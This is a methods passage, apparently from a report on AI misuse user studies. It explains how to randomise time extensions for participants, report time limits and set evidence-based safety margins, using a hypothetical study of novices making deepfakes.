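An extension is the most direct test of a participant's forecast because it gives them the time they asked for. Researchers should offer one to everyone who was still working at the limit, or to a random sample of them if the budget can't cover everyone.

Giving extra time only to the most promising people instead would make the estimated success rate much too high. In the earlier hypothetical example, 20 people said that they could finish with more time, and their chances of being right ranged from 70 per cent for the eight with a finished component to 10 per cent for the seven with nothing working. If all 20 got an extension, the expected success rate would be 39 per cent, or about eight people. If only the ten who looked closest to finishing got one, the expected rate would be 62 per cent, or about six people. Applying that rate to all 20 would predict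 about 12 successes instead of eight.

Asking for volunteers causes a similar problem, because the people who stay are likely to be keener, more confident or less busy. With a random draw, any such differences between the people who get an extension and those who don't are due to chance. Researchers can reduce those differences by drawing separately from each group, for example by randomly choosing four of the eight people with a finished component.

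The draw should also include some people who did not say they would finish. Otherwise the study will measure how often confident people are right but miss those who underestimated themselves.

The extension has to continue the original session as closely as possible, with the same files, equipment, tools and access to help. If it takes place on another day, participants may have read a tutorial or asked a friend in the meantime. A real fraudster might do the same, but the result would no longer isolate the effect of two more hours.

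### Why the announcement matters

Participants who know about the extension in advance may work differently in the first two hours. They might choose a tool more carefully or try a slower method, and so be less likely to finish by the original limit. Adding the extension to measure F(4) would then lower F(2).

Payment can increase the temptation to stall. Suppose that a finished fake earns a $10 bonus, and that half of those who fail will get another $35 for two more hours, with the bonus still available. Someone about to finish can take the $10 now or stall for an even chance of $45, worth $22.50 on average. Most people probably wouldn't give up another two hours for that, but some would. Researchers can remove the temptation by giving people who finish early the same chance of paid work on another task.

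Telling participants nothing also has drawbacks. Some may have made other plans, so those able to stay on would not be a random group, and participants are entitled to know broadly what they are agreeing to. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone at recruitment that some people will be invited to do further paid work, without giving the rule for choosing them. An ethics board should approve this, since *Principles and Guidelines* requires any study that uses deception to get such approval and to give participants an explanation afterwards.

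Some people will decline the offer to continue. If ten people receive it, eight accept and four succeed, the success rate is 40 per cent of those invited and 50 per cent of those who continued. The lower figure also reflects unwillingness to continue, which may only be due to other commitments. Researchers should report both figures and people's reasons for declining.

### What ten extensions can settle

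Suppose researchers draw ten of the 20 confident participants at random, all ten accept two more hours, and four succeed. The estimate is that 40 per cent of such people are right, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 17 to 69 per cent.

The earlier example showed what would follow if 90, 45 or 20 per cent of the 20 were right. Four successes in ten rule out 90 per cent, so it would no longer be reasonable to believe nearly everyone. That result also makes it unlikely that only one such claim in ten is right. But 45 and 20 per cent both remain possible, and the researchers still couldn't say whether most of the confident people were wrong.

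The estimate for the whole group is also uncertain. Each person given an extension represents two of the 20, so four successes suggest eight. Adding the nine who finished in the original session and one of the ten who made no claim gives 18 of 39, or 46 per cent, after four hours. The confidence interval puts the figure between about 34 and 61 per cent, and even the low end is well above the 23 per cent measured at two hours. The range for novices in general would be wider, because this one applies only to these 39 people and relies on a guess about the ten who made no claim.

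Giving all 20 an extension would double the numbers but still leave a wide interval, from 22 to 61 per cent with eight successes. To narrow it to about ten points either side of 40, researchers would need to give extensions to about 90 people. If they offered extensions to half of the confident participants, and such participants were as common as in this example, the study would need to start with about 350 people.

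A few extensions are still useful. Before them, the share of the 20 who would finish in two more hours could have been anything from none to all. Extensions also show what stops people in the third and fourth hours, which no forecast can. However, the result applies only up to four hours. The six who failed again might have finished in the fifth hour, and researchers who care about that hour can draw some of them for another extension.

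### What a report should state about time

Readers often can't tell how long participants had. One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that model cards, the documents developers publish about their models, often leave this unclear: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

McCaslin and colleagues address time limits for a different kind of test. They require developers who compare a model's score on a chemical or biological benchmark with people's scores to report how much time the people had. For full marks, the report must also say how long people spent on a typical question. In their invented example, experts had eight hours, a limit based on a pilot with three other experts. The experts spent 7.5 minutes on the average question, and one who had technical trouble got an extra hour.

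Too short a limit lowers participants' measured ability. This makes a model look more dangerous when the study compares it with those participants, but it makes misuse look harder when the study counts how many people can misuse a tool.

*Principles and Guidelines* is much closer in subject to misuse user studies, but none of its 33 guidelines explicitly tells researchers to report the participants' time limit. One guideline is to report the study's setting, including its timing. Another is to report start and finish times, and results with and without an adjustment for time spent. A template for stating conclusions includes the study period, which could mean a two-hour session or the three months in which the team ran all the sessions. The framework lists short studies as a threat to validity and gives a two-hour session as an example, but the threat it describes is that the effects of AI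 may not last for weeks afterwards. It does not discuss participants who run out of time. Readers might still find the limit in the full protocol, which the framework recommends publishing.

A report on a misuse user study should therefore state:

- whose misuse the study represents, and how long such a person would have
- the limit, how the researchers chose it, and whether participants knew it
- whether the clock stopped for breaks, faults, long computations and checkpoints
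- the time of every success, or a completion curve
- how many of the others were still working, had given up or had lost their connection
- the furthest milestone that each person reached, and what was holding them up at the end
- how many people were eligible for an extension, received an offer, accepted and succeeded, and how the researchers chose them
- the dates of the sessions and the versions of the tools

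Most of this fits in one table, but the headline result should also include the time limit. Readers could easily take "Novices succeeded in 23 per cent of cases" as an upper limit on what novices can do. A longer version is much harder to misread: "Nine of 39 students made a complete video within two hours, using any tool and with an adviser available."

### What success and failure show

Success within the limit shows that people like the participants can do the task under the study's conditions, but failure doesn't show that they can't, because they might have succeeded with more time. Suppose a company will add safeguards if at least 40 per cent of novices could misuse its product in eight hours. If 60 per cent succeed in a two-hour study, the threshold is met, sampling error aside, because the share who have succeeded can't fall with more time. If only 20 per cent succeed, the company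 still doesn't know whether the share would reach 40 per cent by eight hours.

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say whether a test can "rule in" a dangerous capability, "rule out" one, or do both. A short misuse study can rule in a capability but is poorly suited to ruling one out.

The asymmetry has limits. A participant may succeed only because of an adviser, a friend's secret help or a generous standard of quality, none of which a misuser can count on. A success is also weak evidence of what people with less time than the participants could do. And the asymmetry does not apply to uplift, which can shrink or grow with more time.

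Failure becomes better evidence as researchers rule out other explanations for it. If the last success came an hour before the limit, most of those who had not succeeded had given up, and none of ten people given an extension succeeded, it is reasonable to think that the ceiling is not far above the measured rate. Even then, no successes among ten people is compatible with a true rate of up to 28 per cent among people like them. The result would also cover only the route the researchers tested. As one practitioner pointed out to Paskov and colleagues, finding no uplift on one pathway to harm does not rule out uplift on others.

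### Safety margins and their critics

A safety margin is an allowance for what a test may have missed. A company that would act if half of novices could make a convincing deepfake might decide to act when a two-hour study finds that a quarter can. The argument for a margin is that acting unnecessarily is easier to undo than acting too late. Unnecessary safeguards annoy legitimate users but can be relaxed later, whereas a tool whose underlying model anyone can download is very hard to recall.

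Critics can object that adding an allowance for time, without measuring the effect of more time, makes any result alarming. If three people in 100 succeed, someone can say that 60 would have done so with another month, and no two-hour study could prove them wrong. Allowances also multiply, so a reviewer who raises a 10 per cent success rate by half for time, by half again for better tools and by half again for more skilled users reaches 34 per cent without any new evidence. Paskov and colleagues warn that poorly designed studies can lead to unnecessary restrictions on useful applications as well as to false confidence.

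The objection is stronger against margins chosen after seeing the result than against a margin with a stated number of hours and a way to test it. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance. For a time allowance, researchers could commit beforehand to replacing their assumption with the success rate found in the extensions. If 20 people received two more hours and none succeeded, probably no more than about 16 per cent of such people would finish in that time, and researchers would have to shrink the margin accordingly.

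Applying the margin to the people who did not finish is also better than applying it to the success rate. Doubling the rate gives 46 per cent for the open-ended deepfake session, but an impossible 117 per cent for the session with prescribed tools. Assuming instead that 40 per cent of those still working would finish in two more hours can never push the rate above 100 per cent, and it adds nothing for people who had already succeeded or given up for good.

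With a measured margin, the decision may be easier than the wide interval suggests. In the hypothetical example, between 34 and 61 per cent of participants would have succeeded in four hours. If the company's threshold is 30 per cent, it should act. If the threshold is 70 per cent, time alone gives it no reason to act, provided nobody it is worried about would spend longer than four hours. If the threshold is 50 per cent, the result is inconclusive, and the company should pay for more extensions before it decides.

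Without extensions, the company still has to assume something about the people who ran out of time. Using the two-hour rate unadjusted assumes that none of them would have finished. Like the assumption the critics object to, this one has not been tested, and it is probably wrong for the nine people who had already cloned Kevin's voice with the prescribed tools.
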